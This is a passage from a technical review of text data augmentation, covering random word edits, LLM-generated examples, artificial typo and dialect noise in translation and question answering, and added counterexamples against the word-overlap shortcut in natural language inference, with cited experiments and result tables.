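Deleting random words sometimes helps a model more than careful edits do, which would be surprising if wrong labels were the main drawback of augmentation. In Okimura and colleagues' experiment with BERT and a tenth of the data, random deletion was the best of the 12 methods, ahead of synonym replacement. Wei and Zou also found that deletion gave the highest gains of their four edits at low rates. In Chen and colleagues' tests, deletion beat synonym replacement on Yahoo questions but lost to it on film reviews.

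Augmentation can help partly because light damage rarely changes the label. Chen and colleagues point out that several words usually indicate the right class, so a text can safely lose a few of them. Deleting words at a rate of 0.1 seldom removes every word that expresses an opinion. Wei and Zou found that heavy deletion severely hurt accuracy.

They also tried to check the labels directly by plotting a network's internal representations of 'pro' and 'con' product comments and their variants. The variants lay close to their originals, but this doesn't show that the labels were still correct, because the network could have failed to detect a change in meaning.

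A model may also learn more from deletion than from synonym replacement. A pretrained model probably treats "film" and "movie" much the same already, so swapping one for the other gives it little to learn. Removing a word forces it to use the rest of the sentence. In the terms of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, deletion would then add more diversity with a modest loss of affinity, though nobody in these studies measured this for text.

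Wei and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes from expecting variants to stand in for real text. Many training programs alter every example and never show the model an original. They propose treating the variants as a separate, auxiliary task, "classify this damaged sentence", and training on both tasks at once:

$$J(\theta)=\gamma_O J_O(\theta)+\gamma_{\text{aug}}J_{\text{aug}}(\theta),\qquad \gamma_O+\gamma_{\text{aug}}=1.$$

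J_O is the average loss on the originals, J_aug is the average loss on the variants, and the two γ values weight these losses. In the earlier formula for augmented training, γ_O is the chance of choosing "do nothing". The model still learns what real sentences look like from the originals, so the variants no longer have to resemble real sentences.

Wei and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks, giving every model the same number of training updates. The table compares training on variants alone with training on originals and variants weighted equally. It lists each method's best editing rate α and average gain in points.

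| Edit | Variants alone | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | +1.3 (α = 0.05) | +2.1 (α = 0.3) |
| Random deletion | +1.8 (α = 0.1) | +2.5 (α = 0.4) |
| Random insertion | +0.7 (α = 0.05) | +2.2 (α = 0.5) |
| Random swap | +1.4 (α = 0.05) | +2.5 (α = 0.4) |

With the originals present, the best rates were four to ten times higher, and all four edits produced larger gains. Insertion and swapping benefited most, perhaps because they keep all the original words. The experiment used a simple classifier on top of a fixed BERT, so the gains may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned model. Okimura and colleagues also mixed originals with variants but found no gain on full datasets.

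Another way to limit the damage is to train on the variants first and the originals afterwards. In Okimura and colleagues' smallest datasets, this order turned GPT-2's losses into small gains for seven of the 12 methods. On the full datasets, only one of the 24 combinations of model and method beat no augmentation, by 0.04 points. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found a larger effect with images. Turning every picture upside down throughout training cut accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third left the model slightly better than the baseline. So a variant that looks nothing like real data can still help, as long as the model also learns from real examples.

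### Simple edits against language models

Large language models write more fluent and varied text than these edits produce, but this helps in training classifiers mostly when the dataset is very small. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, ran 267,300 fine-tunings on six datasets to compare paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B with older methods, the best of which used BERT to insert words. In most cases the difference was not statistically significant. Where paraphrasing helped, with 5 to 20 seed examples per class, it raised accuracy by a relative 2–11% under full fine-tuning. With 30 or more seeds, the gain fell to 0.5–4%, and word insertion did better more often.

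Making 15 variants of each of 100 seeds per class cost about $5 with a language model, $3 with back-translation and $0.30 with word insertion. The 16-fold difference between the language model and word insertion matters for millions of texts, but for a small dataset all three sums are trivial next to the cost of a developer's time. Back-translation did poorly because about 80% of its output was duplicates.

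More recent comparisons have not overturned this conclusion. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) tested 11 methods on seven datasets, some with very rare classes. The strongest reference method, EmbSMOTE, picks a point between two examples of a rare class on a numerical map of sentence meanings, then adds a copy of the real training text nearest to that point, so it only repeats real examples of rare classes. No language-model method did significantly better, and EmbSMOTE's lead grew as the classes became more unequal in size, reaching 0.063 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1 for a dataset with 28 emotions. Variety of wording had almost no relation to accuracy. According to Inoshita, a 2025 study of emotion classification, *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, likewise found that back-translation and paraphrasing can match or beat writing new examples from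 scratch.

Augmentation helps less with tasks that label individual words. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* compared sentences generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash with back-translation as extra training data for marking names and parts of speech in Hausa and Fongbe. Most scores rose or fell by less than half a point. The exception was marking names in Fongbe, where adding about 500 generated sentences to 4,343 real ones lowered F1 by 1.81 points, probably because the generator often marked the wrong start or end of a name.

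Generated examples are most useful where there is hardly any labelled text. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3 70B ten real examples per prompt and had it write new ones in 11 languages. Up to about 100 generated examples trained a smaller model roughly as well as the same number of human-labelled ones. Beyond that, more human-labelled examples kept improving the model, while the gains from generated ones levelled off. At 400 examples the gap was up to 10 points in languages with little available text, and up to 5 points in English and German.

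With as few as 50 generated examples, the smaller models also classified better on average than Llama-3 70B itself. On English sentiment, however, the fine-tuned small model stayed behind Llama. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller models, since Llama classified without seeing any examples, whereas the generated training data drew on ten real ones. None of these studies used a leading 2026 model as the generator, and a stronger one might write more varied examples. But Cegin and colleagues left out GPT-4 because earlier work had found that larger generators brought little extra accuracy.

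## Does training on artificial noise prepare a system for the way people really write?

Training on artificial typing errors can make a model better at handling real misspellings, but only if the artificial errors are of the right kinds. It does little to help with slang, abbreviations or an unfamiliar style. Researchers call all such departures from standard text *noise*. Much of what they know about it goes back to two machine translation experiments that reached opposite conclusions.

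### Two experiments on misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate TED talks into English from French, German and Czech. They made four kinds of artificial noise, shown here on the word "noise":

- swapping two neighbouring letters ("nosie")
- scrambling all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe")
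- scrambling every letter ("iones")
- replacing one letter with an adjacent key ("noide")

The natural noise consisted of real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from texts by language learners. These replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling, about 40% of the words in the German test set.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much of a machine translation also appears in a human translation of the same text. If p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that appear in the human version, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words, then

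$$\text{BLEU}=100\,b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The factor b is 1, or lower if the machine's version is shorter than the human one. If the human translation is "The actors are fantastic" and the machine writes "The actors are great", the four shares are ¾, ⅔, ½ and 0, so the score is 0 even though the translation is good. Researchers therefore pool the counts over a whole test set. BLEU is useful for comparing systems on the same test, but it is not a percentage of correct translations.

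The table gives Belinkov and Bisk's BLEU scores for German.

| Training text | Clean test | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 14.02 |
| Swaps | 32.66 | 13.37 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.87 | 13.88 |
| Full scrambles | 33.65 | 14.47 |
| Full scrambles and keyboard slips | 32.03 | 15.59 |
| Real misspellings | 25.79 | 34.59 |
| Full scrambles, keyboard slips and real misspellings | 31.29 | 31.60 |

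Training on artificial noise alone raised scores on real misspellings by at most 1.6 points in any of the three languages, and did not raise them in Czech. Training on real misspellings worked far better, though it lowered the score on clean German by nine points. The comparison overstates this advantage, because the misspellings in the training and test sets came from the same list.

Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the real German errors to see what the artificial noise lacked. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", which sounds the same. Another 32% were omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the four kinds of artificial noise removes a letter or is based on pronunciation.

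*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used the same talks and similar lists of real misspellings, but a different mixture of artificial noise. Each time a word came up in training, there was a 60% chance that the program left it alone and a 10% chance of each of four changes: deleting a letter ("whale" became "whle"), inserting one ("wxhale"), substituting a random one ("whalz") or swapping two ("wahle"). The model saw none of the collected misspellings until the test. These are the BLEU scores for German.

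| Test words misspelled | Clean training | Noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest rate, noisy training recovered half of the points lost to misspellings but lowered the score on clean text by 0.67. The recovery was smaller in French (28%) and Czech (21%).

Karpukhin and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, removing one kind of noise at a time and retraining. Without deletion, the score on heavily misspelled German fell by 8.38 points, to 14.96. Removing insertion instead lowered the score by 4.53 points, substitution by 3.11 and swaps by only 0.27. They attribute this to deletion and insertion moving the remaining letters, which teaches the model not to depend on exact positions. A simpler reason may be that people often leave letters out. In Belinkov and Bisk's sample, omissions made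 up a third of the errors, and some of the phonetic errors, including "Trozdem", also drop a letter.

The kind of noise probably explains only part of the disagreement. Training on swaps alone raised Karpukhin and colleagues' score by 1.55 points but lowered Belinkov and Bisk's by 0.65. Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word and reused one noisy copy of the training set, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and made new errors each time. The two teams also used different networks. Neither experiment separates these causes, but the ablation shows that the choice of errors matters a great deal when everything else stays the same.

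### Real posts and real users

Both experiments used real misspellings artificially, inserting them into tidy transcripts at rates few writers reach. When Karpukhin and colleagues tested their method on Reddit posts, it made almost no difference. The score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French, and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English.

Their own results on the talks would lead us to expect roughly this. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in these posts are misspelled. At a similar rate of misspelling in the German talks, noisy training gained 0.22 points. Reddit posts differ from standard text mainly in other ways, such as new words and names, borrowings from English, loose grammar and emoticons. Even their unusual spellings are often deliberate. For example, French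 speakers shorten "catholique" to "catho", which a program that edits letters at random will hardly ever do.

Peters and Martins found further signs that spelling is not the main difficulty. Running a spelling corrector on the posts before translation lowered the scores of all four of their systems by at least one point on COMET, a score that a trained model assigns by comparing translations. This is weak evidence, because the correctors weren't trained on social media and introduced errors. But further training on real Reddit posts and their translations raised the scores of both models they tried it on by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

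One response is to make the artificial noise more like the errors people make. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues, 2019) does this for social media, using both rules and a form of back-translation. For *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) instead measured how often people make each kind of mistake, using collections of texts in which annotators had corrected every error. Their program imitates these rates for missing accents, wrong capitals, spelling, word endings, punctuation, spacing, word order and common phrases.

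Overall error rates varied widely between groups of writers, from 4.7% of words in essays by native English-speaking students to 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. Náplava and colleagues trained a program to analyse Czech grammar, and it did best on each group's simulated errors when the training noise occurred at about that group's rate.

They then tested Czech-to-English translation on 2,223 sentences that people had typed into a translation website, errors included. Training on the imitated errors raised BLEU from 43.3 to 47.0. The model trained on clean text scored 50.9 on hand-corrected versions of the sentences, so noisy training recovered about half of the points lost to errors. Correcting the sentences with a separate program before translation gave only 44.1. This is better evidence than the tests on misspelled talks, because nobody chose where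 the errors went. It doesn't contradict the Reddit result, because the errors here lowered the score by more than seven points, which left room for the training to help.

### How a wrong rate misstates a risk

Developers also use artificial noise to estimate how much harm real errors will do. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) tested such estimates on four models that find the answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. A program gave each word of a question a 25% chance of a keyboard slip, which produced questions like "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" For comparison, three people retyped the same questions without seeing what they typed, and about 9% of their words contained an error.

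The score is F1, which in this task measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. On average, the artificial typos lowered it by 11.1 points and the real ones by 2.4. A developer who ran only the artificial test would overestimate the harm from these typists' errors by a factor of more than four.

Most of the difference comes from the error rate. Náplava and colleagues found that performance falls roughly in proportion to the number of errors. If that holds here, artificial typos in 9% of words would lower performance by about 4.0 points, much closer to 2.4. The remaining difference may depend on which words contain the errors. In a separate test on BERT, corrupting every noun and adjective lowered performance by 11.7 points, while corrupting every conjunction, pronoun and article lowered it by 6.7.

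But the figure of 2.4 is probably too low for ordinary users. The typists had the correct spelling in front of them, so they made typing slips but few errors from not knowing how to spell a word. Many of the phonetic errors in Belinkov and Bisk's German sample would be of this second kind.

Artificial noise can also understate a risk. Ravichander and colleagues tested models on questions that had passed through speech recognition or machine translation, again comparing an artificial and a more natural version of each kind of noise. The table shows the average loss in F1 across the four models.

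| Source of the errors | Artificial version | More natural version |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Speech recognition | 5.3 | 13.9 |
| Translation from German | 4.6 | 4.1 |

In the artificial speech test, a computer voice read the questions aloud, and the recogniser got 17% of the words wrong, compared with 31% for human speakers. The translation figures are similar, but German is an easy case. BERT lost 6% of its score on questions translated from German and 16% on those translated from Thai.

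The four models ranked in the same order on every noise test, artificial or real, though the drop in performance varied from test to test. BERT was slightly ahead of RoBERTa on clean questions, but RoBERTa did better under every kind of noise. So an unrealistic test can still help a developer choose between models.

Ravichander and colleagues also added artificially noisy questions to BERT's training set. This raised its score on real speech from 67.1 to 75.9 and on real typos from 81.8 to 82.4, but lowered its score on clean questions by 0.8. Simpler repairs did nearly as well or better. Speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation, and restoring the question mark gained 6.5 points on speech. A spellchecker gained 1.4 points on typos, more than twice as much as augmentation.

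### Artificial dialect

Dialects have consistent grammars of their own, so a program can imitate them with rules rather than random edits. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) contains 189 rules covering 50 dialects of English, based on a catalogue in which linguists record the constructions each dialect uses and how common they are. One rule changes "He speaks English" to "He speak English", and another produces "It's some food in the fridge". The program applies a rule at every opportunity if the construction is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is fairly common, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

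Ziems and colleagues asked 72 speakers of ten dialects to check about 19,000 sentence pairs and mark any changes that sounded ungrammatical. Of the 92 rules with enough judgements to assess, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and the rest at least 81%. Speakers accepted whole questions less often: 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, which has more distinctive constructions and so gets more changes per question. If each change is right 95% of the time, a question with eight changes has only a 66% chance of being entirely right.

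The speakers then rephrased or removed the faulty changes, which made the test set more natural. BERT's F1 score was 77.2 on questions in standard American English, 70.8 on the uncorrected Indian English questions and 72.3 on the corrected ones. Testing on the uncorrected questions therefore overstated the loss by about a third, probably because the rules used dialect features more densely than some speakers do. Training on rule-generated Indian English raised the score on the corrected questions to 75.1, recovering more than half of the loss.

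That is encouraging, but the corrected questions started out as the program's output, so they probably resemble its training sentences more than questions Indian speakers wrote unprompted would. BERT's score on the rule-made questions fell most for Singapore English, from 77.2 to 61.5, and that was not one of the ten dialects whose speakers checked the rules. Ziems and colleagues also point out that the catalogue comes from interviews, so its spellings may not match how people write, and that speakers use more or less dialect depending on the situation. The rules also leave out all dialect vocabulary.

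Rules can produce too little dialect as well as too much. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026), a study of Korean dialects, took rules from spoken conversation and applied them to written prose from a language model. Few of the rules fitted the formal prose, so in most cases they applied at only 22–62% of the real rate. For the Jeolla dialect, the rate was 5.4%, compared with 23.2% in real speech. Applying every rule at every opportunity did not close the gap, because the list of dialect features was too short. Increasing the generated training set from 8,600 to 26,600 examples made the model trained on it clearly better at identifying a text's region, but did not clearly improve its understanding of the dialect.

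Language models can rewrite text without fixed rules. *EnDive* (2025) prompted GPT-4o to rewrite test questions in five dialects, giving it three example sentences for each. The examples came from the same catalogue that Ziems and colleagues used, so the approach still depends on what linguists recorded. It also depends on how well the model can reproduce each dialect.

### Typos, dialect and learner English in newer models

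Large models now cope with many typos without special training. Peters and Martins compared conventional translation models, each trained from scratch on one pair of languages, with larger multilingual models and GPT-3.5. On clean English-to-French text, the systems scored within about one COMET point of each other. They then swapped letters in a growing share of the words and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word had a swap. The conventional model would lose 71 points, two larger open models would lose about 20, and GPT-3.5 would lose 4.5. Neither of those open models used a technique designed for robustness to noise.

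The improvement carried over to real text. On Twitter messages that had hand-corrected copies for comparison, errors lowered the estimated quality of English-to-German translation by 6.5 points for the conventional model and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference. One multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters handled swaps almost as badly as the conventional model, while another of similar size did much better. A likely cause is that larger training sets contain more real typos, but nobody has shown this directly.

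Artificial typos still affect models differently from real ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that imitates typing on a particular keyboard, for example by swapping letters only when different hands type them. English readers judged 10.0 of its 15 sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of 15 for random letter edits. Zhao and colleagues compared both with the real Wikipedia typos from *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025). With errors in 10% of words, a small Gemma 3 model scored 46.9 on school mathematics problems with random edits, 53.3 with Wikipedia typos and 53.8 with keyboard-based ones. On reading comprehension, though, the Wikipedia typos lowered scores slightly more than either artificial kind, so random edits do not always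 exaggerate the harm from real typos.

The errors people make also depend on how they type. Japanese writers usually type a word's sound and then choose the written form from a list, so they can easily pick a different word that sounds the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that substituting such words barely affected accuracy, even when it changed the literal meaning of the sentence, whereas replacing characters lowered accuracy much more.

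Language models can now also imitate the phonetic errors that were missing from the 2017 noise. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), a model asked to spell like a Polish beginner wrote "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese". None of these studies of typos trained a current language model on artificial errors and then tested it on real ones, so Belinkov and Bisk's question remains open for such models. The question matters less than it did, because typos now harm models' performance less.

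Learner English involves more than spelling, and newer models still give somewhat worse answers to less skilled prompts. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese prompts about writing tasks and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of skill. They separately varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each on a scale from 1 to 4. The 34 open models they tested did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but the answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale for each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

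Part of this gap may come from how Zhou and colleagues made the variants. For the lowest content level, they asked for vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas, and a vague request gives any reader less information. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so most of it survived, but a worse answer to a vaguer prompt is not necessarily a failure of robustness. This explanation fits the result for mechanics less well, because a misspelled request normally has the same meaning as a correct one. Spelling and punctuation had one of the larger effects on quality, and the effect remained when they compared prompts with closely matched meanings. However, a language model wrote all of the learner English in this test, so the size of the gap for real learners is uncertain.

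## Can added counterexamples teach a model a rare construction?

A few hundred counterexamples can stop a model from treating shared words as proof of entailment, and part of the improvement carries over to constructions not in the added examples. But the model may also replace one shortcut with another, and this change may not show up on an ordinary test set. Both effects appeared in experiments on large language models from 2025 and 2026.

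### The HANS challenge set

The template-made pairs that McCoy and colleagues wrote against the word-overlap rule belong to a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers that rule, under the name *lexical overlap*, and two narrower versions of it:

- *Subsequence* assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
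- *Constituent* assumes that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. It fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

HANS has ten templates for each shortcut, with 1,000 pairs per template. The shortcut gives the right answer on pairs from five of the templates and the wrong answer on the rest. The four models got nearly all of the first half right and mostly failed on the second, as if they always answered "entailment". Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they probably weren't using the shortcuts.

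McCoy and colleagues then made 30,000 new pairs from the same templates and added them to MNLI's training set. BERT now did very well on HANS, but it could have memorised the templates. To check, they left some templates out of the added pairs and tested BERT on pairs from those templates. BERT coped with unfamiliar pairs that depended on an opening adverb, such as "certainly" or "probably", but scored 0% on pairs whose passive premise entails the hypothesis. The added pairs still included passive premises that don't entail the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

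### A few hundred inverted sentences

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) used far fewer additions and made them from MNLI sentences. The best method swapped a sentence's subject and object, as in the El Greco example earlier, and paired the original with the swapped version under the label "neutral". The researchers did not try to make the swapped sentences sound natural ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and they knew that some labels were wrong.

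"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" examines why BERT failed on HANS. If pretraining had not taught BERT the relevant grammar, it would need many examples of each construction. If pretraining had taught BERT the grammar but training on MNLI had not taught it to use that grammar, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS, in percent, before and after adding 1,215 inverted pairs.

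| HANS pairs | Shortcut wrong | Shortcut right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 28 → 73 | 96 → 77 | 62 → 75 |
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 71 → 88 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 51 → 40 |
| Subsequence | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 52 → 54 |
| Constituent | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 56 → 58 |

The average matters because a model that answers "entailment" less often gains in one column and loses in the other. By this measure, BERT got much better at prepositional phrases and relative clauses, although the added examples targeted neither. It barely improved on the subsequence and constituent pairs. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

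BERT's accuracy on passives ended up below the 50% expected from guessing. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT had not learned passives well enough in pretraining. The added examples may also have lowered its accuracy, because they teach that reversing two nouns changes a sentence's meaning. This is not always true of passives, since "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors".

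Adding 101 inverted pairs raised accuracy from 28% to 46% on examples where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Adding 405, about 0.1% of the training set, raised it to 71%, but tripling that number added only two more percentage points. Shuffling the words at random and attaching random labels did not help.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a general way to tell whether a failure comes from the training data or from the model. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, train it a little further on examples from a challenge set, and test it on both. They distinguish three outcomes.

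| Outcome | Likely explanation | Challenge sets with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model does well on both | The original data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes | The model cannot adapt to the challenge | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict | Numerical reasoning, misleading sentences in passages |

For word overlap and negation, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for ESIM, the inference model mentioned earlier. But those challenge sets add a fixed phrase, "and true is true" or "and false is not true", to each hypothesis. ESIM could have learned to ignore the phrase without learning anything about negation. So adding a few examples can show that a failure is easy to repair, but not what the model learned from them.

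On the numerical reasoning set, ESIM closed the entire gap with 100 examples, too few to teach arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". They also warn that if nearly all challenge examples have the same label, a model may learn to give that label. Any method that adds only non-entailments runs this risk.

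### The number-sequence experiment

In real text, it is hard to tell which feature a model is using, so Jha and colleagues built an artificial task in which they controlled every feature. Each input is a list of ten numbers, and the model has to answer 1 if the list has the intended feature and 0 if it does not. The shortcut feature is the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the list. They tried four intended features, shown here with shortened lists.

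| Intended feature | Example | Difficulty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| Its first and last numbers match | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Any number appears twice in a row | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

The difficulty score is a *minimum description length*, roughly how much information a model still needs about the answers while it learns to detect the feature. A feature that the model learns quickly has a low score.

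The initial training set had 200,000 lists. Half had both the shortcut and the intended feature, and half had neither, so checking for a 2 always gave the right answer. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample: lists with only the shortcut (answer 0) and lists with only the intended feature (answer 1). They tried ten amounts of each, from none to 100,000, in every combination. With four intended features and about three runs per combination, they trained 1,191 models. The test lists used numbers that did not appear in training, so memorising particular numbers would not help.

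In natural language inference, a model can use word overlap as a shortcut for judging entailment. Some counterexamples share words without entailment, such as "man bites dog" paired with "dog bites man". Others are entailments that share few words with their premises. Programs can easily generate the first type from templates, but the second type probably needs human writers.

Jha and colleagues used regression to estimate how each kind of added example affected accuracy, controlling for the other conditions. The coefficients below correspond to a roughly 30-fold increase in the number of added examples.

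| Lists added | Effect on accuracy: shortcut only | Effect on accuracy: intended feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 0.37 | 0.03 (p = 0.25) |
| Intended feature only | −0.14 | 0.46 |

Adding shortcut-only lists taught the models to handle such lists, but had no clear effect on how they handled lists with only the intended feature. (If there were no real effect, chance would produce a coefficient this far from zero about a quarter of the time.) One reason is that the models can still learn another wrong rule, "answer 1 if the list has both a 2 and the intended feature". This rule fits the original training data and every shortcut-only list, and fails only when the intended feature appears without a 2. For the two hardest features, models given many shortcut-only lists behaved much as if they had learned this rule. They became perfect on the other three kinds of test list but never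 did well on lists with only the intended feature.

Small additions could also produce a misleading improvement. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 lists with only the intended feature, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on such lists but stayed flat or fell on lists with neither feature. The models had started with the rule "no 2 means 0", and the additions pushed them towards "no 2 means 1", even when the intended feature was absent. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of list together only with larger additions, and no rule about the number 2 alone can achieve that. Adding shortcut-only lists gave a similar but noisier pattern.

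The number of shortcut-only lists the models needed depended heavily on how difficult the intended feature was. When the feature was "contains a 1", models learned it even if the training data had 10,000 lists with both features for every shortcut-only list. When it was a number appearing twice in a row, equal numbers of the two kinds of list were often not enough. The models stopped relying on the 2, but many did not use the repeated number properly.

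*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) proposes that networks tend to learn the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data. Suppose the shortcut takes 10 bits to describe, plus 10 bits for each exception, while the intended rule takes 1,010 bits and has no exceptions. The shortcut gives the shorter description until the data contain 100 exceptions. Each counterexample is an exception to the shortcut, so an intended rule that takes more bits to describe would need more counterexamples.

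This result may not apply to real language systems, because the experiment used a small network with no pretraining, one shortcut and one intended feature. The original training set was always the same size, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the turning point was 2,000 examples or 1% of the data. The experiment also started from a more extreme dataset than MNLI, which already has plenty of entailments without the full shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, count 130,541 entailments in MNLI's training set, of which only 2,139 have complete word overlap.

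Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, argue that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. This fits Min and colleagues' results. BERT probably already represented subjects and objects, which would explain why 405 pairs were enough even though they made up much less than 1% of the data.

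### When counterexamples are too common

Added counterexamples also change how often the shortcut is right in the training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs with high word overlap, and 900 of them are entailments. A model that sees only the overlap does best by always answering "entailment", and is wrong on 10% of these pairs. If a developer adds k non-entailments made from templates, the share of entailments becomes

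$$P(\text{entailment}\mid\text{overlap})=\frac{900}{1000+k}.$$

With k = 1,600 added counterexamples, the share of entailments among high-overlap training pairs drops from 0.90 to 0.35. Once k passes 800, a model that uses only overlap does best on the training set by answering "not entailed" for every high-overlap pair. In real use, where 90% of these pairs are still entailments, that model is wrong on 90% of them instead of 10%. A model that can distinguish the added construction can avoid this by answering "not entailed" for that construction alone.

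The starting share is realistic, since 89% of the overlap pairs in MNLI's training set are entailments. Min and colleagues' 1,215 inverted pairs would lower this to about 59%, if all of them count as overlap pairs. Entailment would still be the best answer, but their model's accuracy on HANS entailments fell from 96% to 77%. McCoy and colleagues added far more pairs, but half were entailments, so the share of entailments stayed above 50%. Including examples of both answers for each construction is a simple precaution against results like the 0% on passives, which can happen when one answer is missing.

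Zhang and Pavlick distorted the frequencies in the other direction by further training Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on generated pairs in which every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. The model's accuracy on HANS pairs that break the overlap rule fell towards zero.

The damage in the worked example would barely lower accuracy on an ordinary test set. Overlap pairs make up about 0.6% of MNLI's training set. If the test set is similar, raising the error rate on them from 10% to 90% would lower overall accuracy by only half a point. The steady 84% on MNLI in Min and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence that the additions did no harm.

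### Rare constructions in larger models

Large language models have been trained on many more rare constructions, but they still fail on some. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "It was herself that Anna blamed" and the ungrammatical "It was herself that blamed Anna". Llama-3 70B preferred the correct sentence in only 49.6% of pairs of this type, no better than guessing.

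They then trained a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, from scratch on 100 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They replaced 1% of this text with documents that a language model had written to include one target construction, which appeared about 3,000 times in all. Accuracy on the "herself" type rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. With only about 30 target sentences, it still rose to 72.3%. Generated documents without the target construction raised it only to 44.7%.

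The same treatment helped with eight of the nine constructions on which the model had scored below 50%, but two of the eight stayed below 50% and two more reached only about 52%. The ninth, which requires "themselves" in sentences like "The actors who met Alice admired themselves", did not improve. Overall grammar scores generally held steady or rose slightly, perhaps because the generated documents were varied and the target sentences were a small part of them.

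Learning a construction's meaning seems harder than learning its form. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested models on rare constructions such as "not to mention". Several modestly sized open models handled both form and meaning, but models trained on about as much language as a person encounters failed every test of meaning.

In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) tried to teach models the meanings of eight constructions by fine-tuning them on inference pairs made from templates. One construction was the resultative, as in "She hammered the metal flat", where the hammering makes the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same grammatical form, but burying the scholars did not make them alive. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B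 from 57% to 66% on hand-written tests of the eight constructions. On a test with such look-alikes, its accuracy rose from 33%, which is chance, to only 39%. Mistral-8B gained 14 points on the first test and one on the second.

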